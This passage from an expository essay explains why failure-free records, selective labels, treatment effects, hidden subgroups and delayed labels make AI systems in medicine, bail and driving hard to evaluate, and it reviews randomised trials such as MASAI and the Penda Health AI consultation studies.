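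This is reasonable, but 90% confidence is hard to justify from past successes alone. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all of its n previous projects, an observer with no other information should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. But for each success to count, it would have to be established first, and showing by driving alone that just one earlier car was 100 times safer than a human would have taken about 27.5 billion miles without a death. The prior therefore has to rest mainly on engineering arguments about the backup system, and an assessor who doubts those arguments would again need hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

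### When the assumptions fail

All of these calculations treat the cases as independent draws from unchanging conditions. Hospitals and roads often violate both assumptions.

The rule of three assumes that cases fail independently. If the alert reads the wrong results whenever the link to the laboratory breaks down, every patient that day is at risk together. A hospital with 30,000 clean cases over three years has then in effect observed three years without a breakdown, so it can rule out only breakdowns that happen more than about once a year.

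*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) models an assessor who is not certain that outcomes are independent. As failure-free cases accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rises and then falls, eventually towards zero. Even poor software can go a very long time without failing while conditions stay easy, so beyond a certain length, a failure-free run may be stronger evidence of easy conditions than of good software.

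Reliability also depends on where a system is used. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. For example, a car's excellent record in dry, sunny suburbs is little evidence of how it handles snow.

Updates create a similar problem, because each new version is strictly speaking a different product. If the developer changes the sepsis model every three months, a hospital sees only 2,500 patients per version. A clean record rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 830, however many years the hospital has used the model. An update may be an improvement, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems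 to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

Zhao and colleagues offer two partial answers. If a simple, unchanging backup system provides most of a car's safety, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant as the rest of the software changes. Otherwise, an assessor can carry forward some of the old evidence if she can justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related. A decline in how often human test drivers take over from the software is not enough to justify that belief, since the drivers may have come to trust the car too much.

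### One defect in every copy

Cases may also not be independent because they share a source of error, which matters especially for software because every copy of a model has the same faults. If the 731 hospitals that use Epic's second sepsis model each treated 10,000 patients a year, they would produce about 7.3 million cases. For a fault that depends on the individual patient, such as missing sepsis when a drug masks fever, those cases are a large sample because each patient is another chance to trigger the fault.

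For a fault that arrives in an update, all the hospitals that receive the update count as a single observation. Suppose the developer sends every hospital four updates a year. To show that fewer than 1 update in 100 silences the alert, the rule of three requires 300 good updates in a row, which would take 75 years however many patients the hospitals treat. The number of patients does affect the harm. If an update silenced the alert everywhere for a weekend, and the hospitals resembled the imaginary one where 2% of patients have sepsis and the alert catches 60% of them, it would miss about 480 patients with sepsis whom it would otherwise have caught.

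Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, include distributing updates among the risks that AI developers should assess. They mention the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, in which a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world. They also warn that minor risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale.

One remedy is to have several different programs vote. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculated that such a system, running once a second, would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures are not independent, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

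Experiments suggest that different programs written for the same task do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who gave a million inputs to 27 versions of the same program. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, others are more likely to fail on it too. Two sepsis models from different companies might both miss a patient whose medication masks her fever. Adding a second model probably helps, but a hospital cannot calculate how much by multiplying the two miss rates.

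### What the records leave out

The rule of three also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If staff notice only one in ten, a hospital needs 300,000 apparently clean cases, not 30,000, to show that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. The hospital would also have to know what share of failures staff notice, which it can't learn from the noticed failures alone.

Even a complete count of failures can mislead if it omits the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that watches a driverless car's main software and either allows its plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing real danger. An assessor loses nothing by not recording the type as long as the monitor never fails, but the type can matter enormously after a single failure.

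In the example, the monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without failing, then fails once, and the assessor wants to regain 95% confidence. If the log records only "a failure", she needs about 10 billion more decisions without one. If the log records the type of failure, she needs about 10 trillion by her most cautious calculation. With weaker starting beliefs, her confidence never recovers.

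More information can make the assessor less confident, depending on what she believed beforehand. She may have thought that a good monitor would raise some false alarms but almost never miss a danger. One missed danger is then strong evidence that this monitor is bad. A log that omits the type of error doesn't show her this evidence, and an assessor who tries to be cautious with such a log can end up too optimistic by a factor of a thousand. Salako and Muhammad's figures are illustrative and not tied to crash rates, but the same problem could arise at a hospital that logs "alert error" without noting whether the alert missed a patient or raised a false alarm.

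### Learning from wide use

Developers can reply that wide deployment supplies enough cases. One hospital with 10,000 patients a year would need 90 years to accumulate the 900,000 cases required to detect a doubling of a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The 731 hospitals together, at the same volume each, would reach that total in about 45 days. This helps only if the hospitals record failures in the same way and somebody combines the records.

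However, the evidence arrives only after patients have been exposed. Detecting the doubling takes about 18 failures, whether one hospital collects the cases or 731 do, and roughly nine of those failures would not have happened at the old rate. Wide use shortens the wait without reducing the harm, and it can increase the harm if the records arrive late. If it takes three months to establish what happened to each patient, the hospitals treat another 1.8 million people in that time, and the software fails about 37 more times.

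Developers can limit the exposure by starting with a small deployment. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which a company puts a few driverless cars on the road, uses their safe operation to justify a modest expansion, and repeats the process. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's result that a system that has run without failure for some period has an even chance of running that long again without failure. Such a record supports a modest expansion but not a jump from ten cars to ten thousand.

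A small first stage can reliably catch only fairly common failures. If ten hospitals tried the sepsis alert for three months, they would see 25,000 patients in total. A fault that affects 1 patient in 100,000 would have a 78% chance of not appearing until the other 721 hospitals switched the alert on.

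## Theory of outcomes that the decision itself hides or changes

Pooling the records of 731 hospitals solves the problem of too few cases, but more records do not correct the bias that can arise when a system's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, or change those outcomes. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a doctor who treats a patient after an alert never learns whether the patient would have become ill without treatment.

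### Refused loans and detained defendants

Suppose a bank's software screens 1,000 loan applications, approves 600 and refuses 400. Thirty of the approved borrowers default, a rate of 5%. If nearly all of the refused applicants would have repaid, the software has made hundreds of bad decisions, but the default rate is still 5%. This is the problem of selective labels, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. The bank finds out which approvals were mistaken, but not which refusals were. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* suggests that this imbalance may push decision-makers to be harsher. Appeals expose some wrong refusals, but the people who appeal are self-selected.

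Researchers have studied the problem most closely in bail decisions. In New York City, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and under state law the judge must consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict that risk from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and 15% of those released missed a court date, but nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have missed one if released.

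The usual test of such an algorithm is to check its predictions against the outcomes of the released defendants. But this check can't show whether the algorithm would make better decisions than the judges, who may have jailed people for good reasons that the algorithm can't see, such as how they behaved in court.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) proposed contraction, a way to evaluate an algorithm when outcomes are known only for released defendants. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict judge releases 80. Researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten the algorithm rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. They then compare the number of missed court dates among the remaining 80 with the number among the strict judge's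 80. Because the algorithm chooses only among people the lenient judge released, the researchers never have to guess what a jailed person would have done.

In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that the algorithm could have reduced them by 20.1% by jailing the same number of extra people, or matched the judges' 9.9% by jailing fewer than half as many. The algorithm would have chosen all its extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, whereas the judges chose only a third of theirs from that group.

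This comparison depends on two assumptions. Lenient and strict judges must see similar defendants, which is plausible because the judge in each case depended largely on who was working that day. The lenient judges must also be no better than the strict ones at spotting danger signs that are missing from the algorithm's data. Otherwise the people they released would be unusually safe, and the judges' skill would be mistaken for the algorithm's accuracy. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on defendants released by the lenient judges and applied it to those released by the stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been unusually skilful, the model would have predicted too few missed court dates, but its predictions were about right.

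Contraction can only test rules that are at least as strict as the most lenient judges. It provides no information about the 17% of defendants whom even those judges jailed, so it can't show how many people an algorithm would jail unnecessarily.

To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. The assumption could easily be wrong. In their example, judges never release young defendants with a certain gang tattoo. The algorithm can't see the tattoo, so it treats these defendants as being as safe as young people without it.

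They therefore tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The algorithm still achieved 58% of the estimated reduction in missed court dates, or 44% of the reduction in jailing. This is good evidence that the judges were making avoidable mistakes, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. The simulations also assume that judges would always follow the algorithm, which only a real trial could test.

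A more basic limit of statistical adjustment is that the standard corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of getting a label, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, no amount of data will show what those defendants would have done if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the case where judges have information that the algorithm lacks. For certain measures of error, researchers can then calculate only a range of possible values, unless they assume that the judges' extra information doesn't matter.

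The direct remedy is to make some decisions at random. The bank could approve 100 of its 400 refused applicants by lottery. If 20 of them default, it can estimate that between about 12% and 28% of all the refused applicants would have defaulted, and that the software is therefore refusing mostly good customers. The bank would lose money on the 20 bad loans, which would also hurt the borrowers. A court would find a lottery much harder to justify, because it would have to release people whom a judge considers dangerous.

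### When treatment makes a correct warning look wrong

In medicine, the outcome is often visible, but the decision has changed it. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 40. The other 20 deteriorate, so the alert's measured predictive value is 20%, although 40% of its warnings were correct. If the hospital had measured 40% before doctors started to act on the alert, it might conclude that the software had become less accurate and switch it off.

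Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, discuss a real system with this problem, the sepsis alert TREWS. It estimates the risk that a patient will go into septic shock if she receives only standard care. Earlier research found that the alert led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths in hospital. But when the antibiotics prevent shock, the alert looks like a false alarm.

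A hospital could check the predictions only against patients who received no extra treatment, since nothing has altered their outcomes. But these patients are not typical, because most have low predicted risks, and doctors may have left the high-risk ones without extra treatment because those patients looked well.

Feng and colleagues showed that a hospital can still use untreated patients to detect a change if it compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two assumptions holds. The simpler assumption is that, among patients with the same prediction and recorded characteristics, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have deteriorated without treatment. This assumption fails if doctors notice something relevant that isn't in the records.

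The weaker assumption allows doctors to select patients in this way, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. For example, suppose 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% would deteriorate without treatment, but only 30% of the untreated ones do, because doctors treat those who look worst. The untreated rate therefore understates the true risk by ten points. If it later rises to 45% and the bias is still ten points, the true risk has risen to 55%. The hospital can detect this 15-point rise without knowing the size of the bias.

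Feng and colleagues' method keeps a running total of the differences between predictions and outcomes, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. In one of their tests on simulated patients, doctors trusted the model so much that they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. If the model's errors grew mainly among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than when doctors ignored the model, because few high-risk patients were left untreated. A hospital that relies heavily on a model may therefore be slow to discover that the model has become unreliable.

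In another simulation, doctors responded to the model's decline by relying more on a risk factor that the records omitted. This broke the assumption of constant bias, and statistical power fell by 30% in the worst case. Feng and colleagues consider that case unlikely, because the doctors would have to change their behaviour just as the model declined.

Another approach is to give more weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat. If doctors leave only one in ten such patients untreated, each untreated patient counts as ten. This requires a good estimate of how likely doctors were to treat each patient, which Feng and colleagues doubt hospitals can get while doctors' trust in the software is changing. If doctors treat 99% of some group, a single untreated patient counts as a hundred and can distort the result.

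Hospitals can avoid these assumptions by hiding the alert for a random sample of patients, where that is ethical. In the example of 100 flagged patients, estimating the true predictive value of 40% to within ten percentage points would require hiding about 92 alerts. If staff did not spot the danger themselves, about 37 of those patients would deteriorate, and treatment would have saved about 18 of them. That harm is hard to justify once there is good evidence that an alert works. Hiding alerts is easier to justify earlier, when nobody knows whether the alert helps, and hospitals can also run a full randomised trial at that stage.

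### Harmful forecasts that come true

A prediction can also lead doctors to withhold treatment. If a model forecasts that a patient will die soon, her doctors may decide that a burdensome treatment is futile. If she then dies for lack of treatment, the forecast looks correct.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, illustrate this with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients.

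The following numbers are invented to show the effect on measured accuracy. There are 100 patients of each type.

| | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In this example, 20 more people die when the hospital starts using the model, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, which makes the model appear to have improved. The AUC rises because the survival gap between the two groups has widened.

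Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. The model now divides patients into two groups, and doctors treat only one of them.

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
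| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row, and a successful sepsis alert belongs in the first. A hospital that monitors only the AUC could keep the harmful model and withdraw the beneficial one.

Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks, is more informative. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20 did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can be perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if it made no difference to patients, either because treatment stayed the same or because it changed only for patients on whom treatment had no effect. Good calibration after deployment is therefore a poor sign that a model is useful.

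But a sicker group of patients could also cause poor calibration. Retraining can also remove the warning sign. If the developer retrains the radiotherapy model on the new records, it will predict 20 survivors among patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20 will survive. The model will be well calibrated again, but the hospital will still withhold treatment from the people who need it.

One remedy is to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, and to treat those who would gain most. This requires past records in which doctors treated some patients but not similar others. A hospital that has always given everyone radiotherapy has no records of what happens without it. Even where such records exist, the comparison is unreliable if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons they didn't write down.

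A hospital can also compare survival in each group before and after it adopts the model. In the example, this would show the fall from 40 to 20 survivors, but other changes in care over the same period could have caused that fall. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer trials that randomly give some clinicians access to the model and not others. They acknowledge that their results cover only a simplified setting, since real models use many characteristics and real doctors rarely treat everyone or no one.

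### Groups that nobody recorded

Even when every outcome is visible and unaffected by the decision, an average can hide failures in a small group, such as the imaginary hospital's ten patients whose medication masked their fever. If a group makes up 1% of the patients with a disease and a model misses the disease in half of that group, those misses add only half a percentage point to the overall miss rate.

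A hospital that knows about the group can calculate the group's miss rate separately, given enough cases, but often nobody has recorded who belongs to it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem in X-rays. Its most worrying example is a model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but a radiologist who reviewed its errors found that many of the missed cases were patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

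The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Cases with a drain dominated the average because they made up 80% of the total, but those patients were already being treated. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, so the model was worse at finding the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

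A second model detected hip fractures almost perfectly by the usual measures, with an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1%. Its sensitivity was 90% for subtle fractures, which are also the ones a busy doctor is most likely to overlook. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, but the four or so that the model missed made up about a third of all its misses.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups:

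- Experts can list the important subtypes in advance and label every test case. This is slow, and it misses any subtype that the experts don't think of.
- A specialist can look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how the radiologist found the problem with chest drains. This takes less work, but the specialist may overlook a rare group.
- Software can sort cases into clusters and point out those with many errors. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate the groups that mattered.

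*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a built-in weakness of clustering. Clustering methods usually group images by the model's internal representation of them. But training tends to make a model discard details that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. If such a detail causes the errors, clustering may not find it.

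Subgroup audits also need a lot of data. Testing 40 groups at the usual 5% level would produce two false alarms on average if the model worked equally well for everyone. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but require more cases in each group. The imaginary hospital with 200 sepsis patients a year would take 50 years to see 100 patients from a group that makes up 1% of those patients.

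### Late and wrong labels

All of these checks need correct labels. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that labels are often delayed, expensive or unavailable after deployment.

Delay is especially misleading when a system's false alarms come to light sooner than its misses. Suppose software checks 10,000 screening scans, 100 of which show cancer. It flags 80 of the cancers, and biopsies confirm them within weeks. Five of the 20 missed cancers cause symptoms within a year, and another ten within three years. The software's measured sensitivity is 100% at first, 94% after one year and 84% after three, although its true sensitivity is 80%. By then, the developer may have replaced the software several times. Some patients will have moved away or died of something else, so the hospital will never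 learn about their cancers. When a missed cancer does appear, someone has to re-examine the old scan to decide whether the cancer was already visible, and knowing the outcome can bias that judgement.

The hospital could get an earlier answer by asking radiologists to re-read a random sample of the scans that the software cleared. But only about two in 1,000 of those scans would contain a missed cancer, so the radiologists would need to read thousands to estimate the miss rate. They might also miss the same subtle tumours as the software.

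Labels can also be wrong from the start. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a set of bone and joint X-rays that a radiologist later reviewed. The original labels had marked as abnormal only 60% of the images in which the radiologist found degenerative joint disease. If a model correctly flagged the other 40%, those flags would be counted as false alarms. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this particular error was unlikely to harm patients, because the disease is rarely urgent.

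Sepsis labels are more worrying, because the alert can influence them. In the imaginary hospital, the alert catches 120 of 200 patients with sepsis. If staff diagnose all 120 but only half of the 80 the alert missed, the records will contain 160 cases, and the alert's sensitivity will appear to be 75% instead of 60%. The alert will appear to perform better the more staff rely on it to decide whom to test.

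Wrong labels complicate subgroup audits too. If doctors often fail to diagnose a disease in one group of patients, a model that repeats their mistakes will appear accurate for that group. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Investigators usually need expert review of the cases and sometimes a dedicated experiment.

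Dolin and colleagues suggest that hospitals save expert time by choosing which cases to label, and also watch for changes in the patients or images a model receives, which requires no labels. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner, software can detect that the images look different. That is a reason to check the model, though the new images may cause no errors. A model can also start to fail while its inputs look the same, if the relationship between those inputs and the disease has changed, and detecting that requires labels.

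## Randomised trials of AI-assisted decisions

A hospital cannot observe what would have happened to a treated patient without its software, but a randomised trial can estimate this for a group. Researchers randomly choose which patients, clinicians or wards get the software. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, so outcomes in the group without the software show roughly what would have happened to the other group without it. In a trial of the alert whose measured predictive value fell from 40% to 20% because treatment worked, researchers would record 40 deteriorations per 100 flagged patients where the alert was hidden from staff and 20 where staff could see it. This difference would show that the alert helped.

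Other comparison groups can mislead. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a one-year study in which software flagged 2,906 ward patients as high-risk. Cardiac arrests were about half as common among the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours as among the rest (1.06% against 2.07%). But both groups had alerts and differed in whether staff responded to them. Research on the TREWS sepsis alert similarly compared prompt and slow responders. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, argues that staff probably respond faster on well-staffed shifts and to patients who are more obviously ill, both of which affect survival anyway.

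Researchers often randomise clinicians or wards instead of individual patients, because a doctor cannot forget what she learned from the software when she treats a patient in the comparison group. These cluster-randomised trials need more patients, since those who share a doctor tend to have similar outcomes and so provide less information than unrelated patients.

### Breast screening in Sweden

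The MASAI trial tested AI within Sweden's national breast screening programme. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10; two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to the AI group and 52,872 to the comparison group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

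The early results covered cancers that radiologists found at screening. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later analysis in which they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

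Some of the tumours that screening finds would never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate does not prove that screening misses fewer dangerous cancers. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

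MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, such as less work for radiologists. Researchers must state in advance how much worse would be acceptable, a limit called the non-inferiority margin. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the AI would pass if the trial could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the usual one. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI passed narrowly.

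The best estimate is about 210 fewer interval cancers per million women screened with AI, but the confidence interval runs from about 620 fewer to 320 more, so the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline could easily be due to chance. The 20% non-inferiority margin corresponds to about 350 more interval cancers per million women, and whether the radiologists' saved time justifies that increase is a value judgement that no statistical test can settle.

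The evidence for the AI looks stronger on sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. However, sensitivity here means the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises when screening finds more tumours, including harmless ones. The published rates imply that the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The cancer prevention organisation's experts still see a benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Some of these cancers might have taken more than two years to cause symptoms, in which case the benefit of finding them early would not yet appear in the interval cancer rate.

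### An AI consultation tool in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points during a visit. The tool then shows a green mark for no concerns, a yellow mark for moderate concerns, or a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision.

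*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda randomly assigned clinical officers to work with or without an AI decision-support tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked at OpenAI or Penda.

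Errors in the notes are a surrogate outcome, a measurement used in place of the outcome people care about, usually because it is quicker to collect or occurs more often. A surrogate is useful only if improving it also improves the real outcome. The physicians could see only what the officers had written, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the gain might be better record-keeping. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. When the researchers had another OpenAI model rate the notes, its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger effect may arise because a language model had already assessed the notes during the visit.

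Patients reported no clear benefit. About a week later, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received medicines that physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

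A second trial measured patient outcomes more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

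Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. The adjustment matters because chance had spread the groups unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the comparison group's.

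The notes did improve again. The odds that an officer recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool. The surrogate therefore improved without a detectable improvement in the outcome, either because better notes do little for patients or because the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues had planned to enrol enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 13% fall, which was the reduction in treatment errors in the first study, would take roughly 130,000 patients, according to the standard formula with the trial's own allowance for clustering. The result makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

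Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts in the trial and rated 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of cases. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe, but its discussion includes the caveats that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and had no non-inferiority margin for safety.

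### Sepsis alerts and deaths

Few studies of sepsis alerts have measured deaths. One that did is *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024), a non-randomised before-and-after study of an alert named COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego. It compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the alert began with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

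After the alert was introduced, 9.5% of patients died in hospital, down from 10.3% before. A statistical model of earlier trends predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alert, so Boussina and colleagues estimated that 22 more patients survived. More than half of this estimated benefit comes from a predicted rise in the death rate that was not observed. The prediction may be right, since the model adjusted for season and how ill the patients were. If it is wrong, the only evidence of benefit is the fall of 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

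Other reasons for doubt were that deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals and that no department worked without the alert during the same months. The study also didn't follow patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

The SCREEN trial avoided some of these problems with a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the alert, in random order. The trial covered 45 wards in five hospitals. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the alert would at first run hidden in every ward, and every two months it would become visible in five more. SCREEN's alert applied a simple rule rather than machine learning, but the same design works for either.

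According to Critical Care Reviews, 937 of 29,442 patients with the alert (3.2%) had died in hospital by day 90, compared with 961 of 30,613 without it (3.1%). After statistical adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (confidence interval 7% to 23% lower). The adjusted result would mean one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, whereas the raw figures suggest that no deaths were avoided.

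Stepped-wedge trials need some adjustment because more wards have the alert in later months, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the alert. The pandemic began partway through this trial, and hospitals turned some of the wards into intensive care units. The adjusted result may well be the better estimate, but it depends on how well the statistical model accounted for those changes. A physician writing in Sensible Medicine criticised the published report for not discussing the near-zero difference in raw death rates.

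### Harms that these studies could have missed

The rule of three (an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate of a harm if none of n patients suffers it) works only for harms that reviewers would recognise as caused by the software, such as one that results from reading another patient's blood results. Many harms look like those that occur without AI. A tumour that the AI overlooked, for example, is counted as one more interval cancer, so researchers can detect the problem only by comparing totals, which is much less sensitive. The last column of the table shows how many extra cases would be consistent with the published confidence intervals.

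| Study | Group with the software | Highest rate of a recognisable harm that nobody saw | Extra ordinary-looking harm that the totals allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 53,043 women | 1 in 17,700 | 1 interval cancer per 3,200 women |
| SCREEN | 29,442 patients | 1 in 9,800 | 1 death per 330 patients, before adjustment |
| Second Penda trial | 4,693 patients | 1 in 1,600 | 1 death or hospital admission per 290 patients |
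| COMPOSER | 1,152 sepsis patients | 1 in 380 | Unknown, as there was no simultaneous comparison group |

Penda's clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year, so a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,600 could occur 250 times a year. The first Penda study covered 20,589 visits with the tool, and its reviewers found no case where the tool's advice had caused harm. That would lower the upper limit on the rate of harm to about 1 in 6,900, but only for harms that staff reported. Staff filed just seven safety reports about those visits.

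The limits for the other studies are optimistic too. For example, the COMPOSER study did not examine individual deaths for signs that the alert had misled staff. Its limit of 1 in 380 would hold only if it had checked every patient and found no such signs.

An average benefit can also hide new errors. MASAI's rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If the AI helped radiologists find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed, but caused them to miss 14 that two radiologists would have found, the total would still fall from 93 to 82. Such new errors are plausible because only one radiologist reads a scan that the AI scores below 10. The AI may also underrate the same unusual type of tumour at every clinic, whereas radiologists' oversights vary from person to person.

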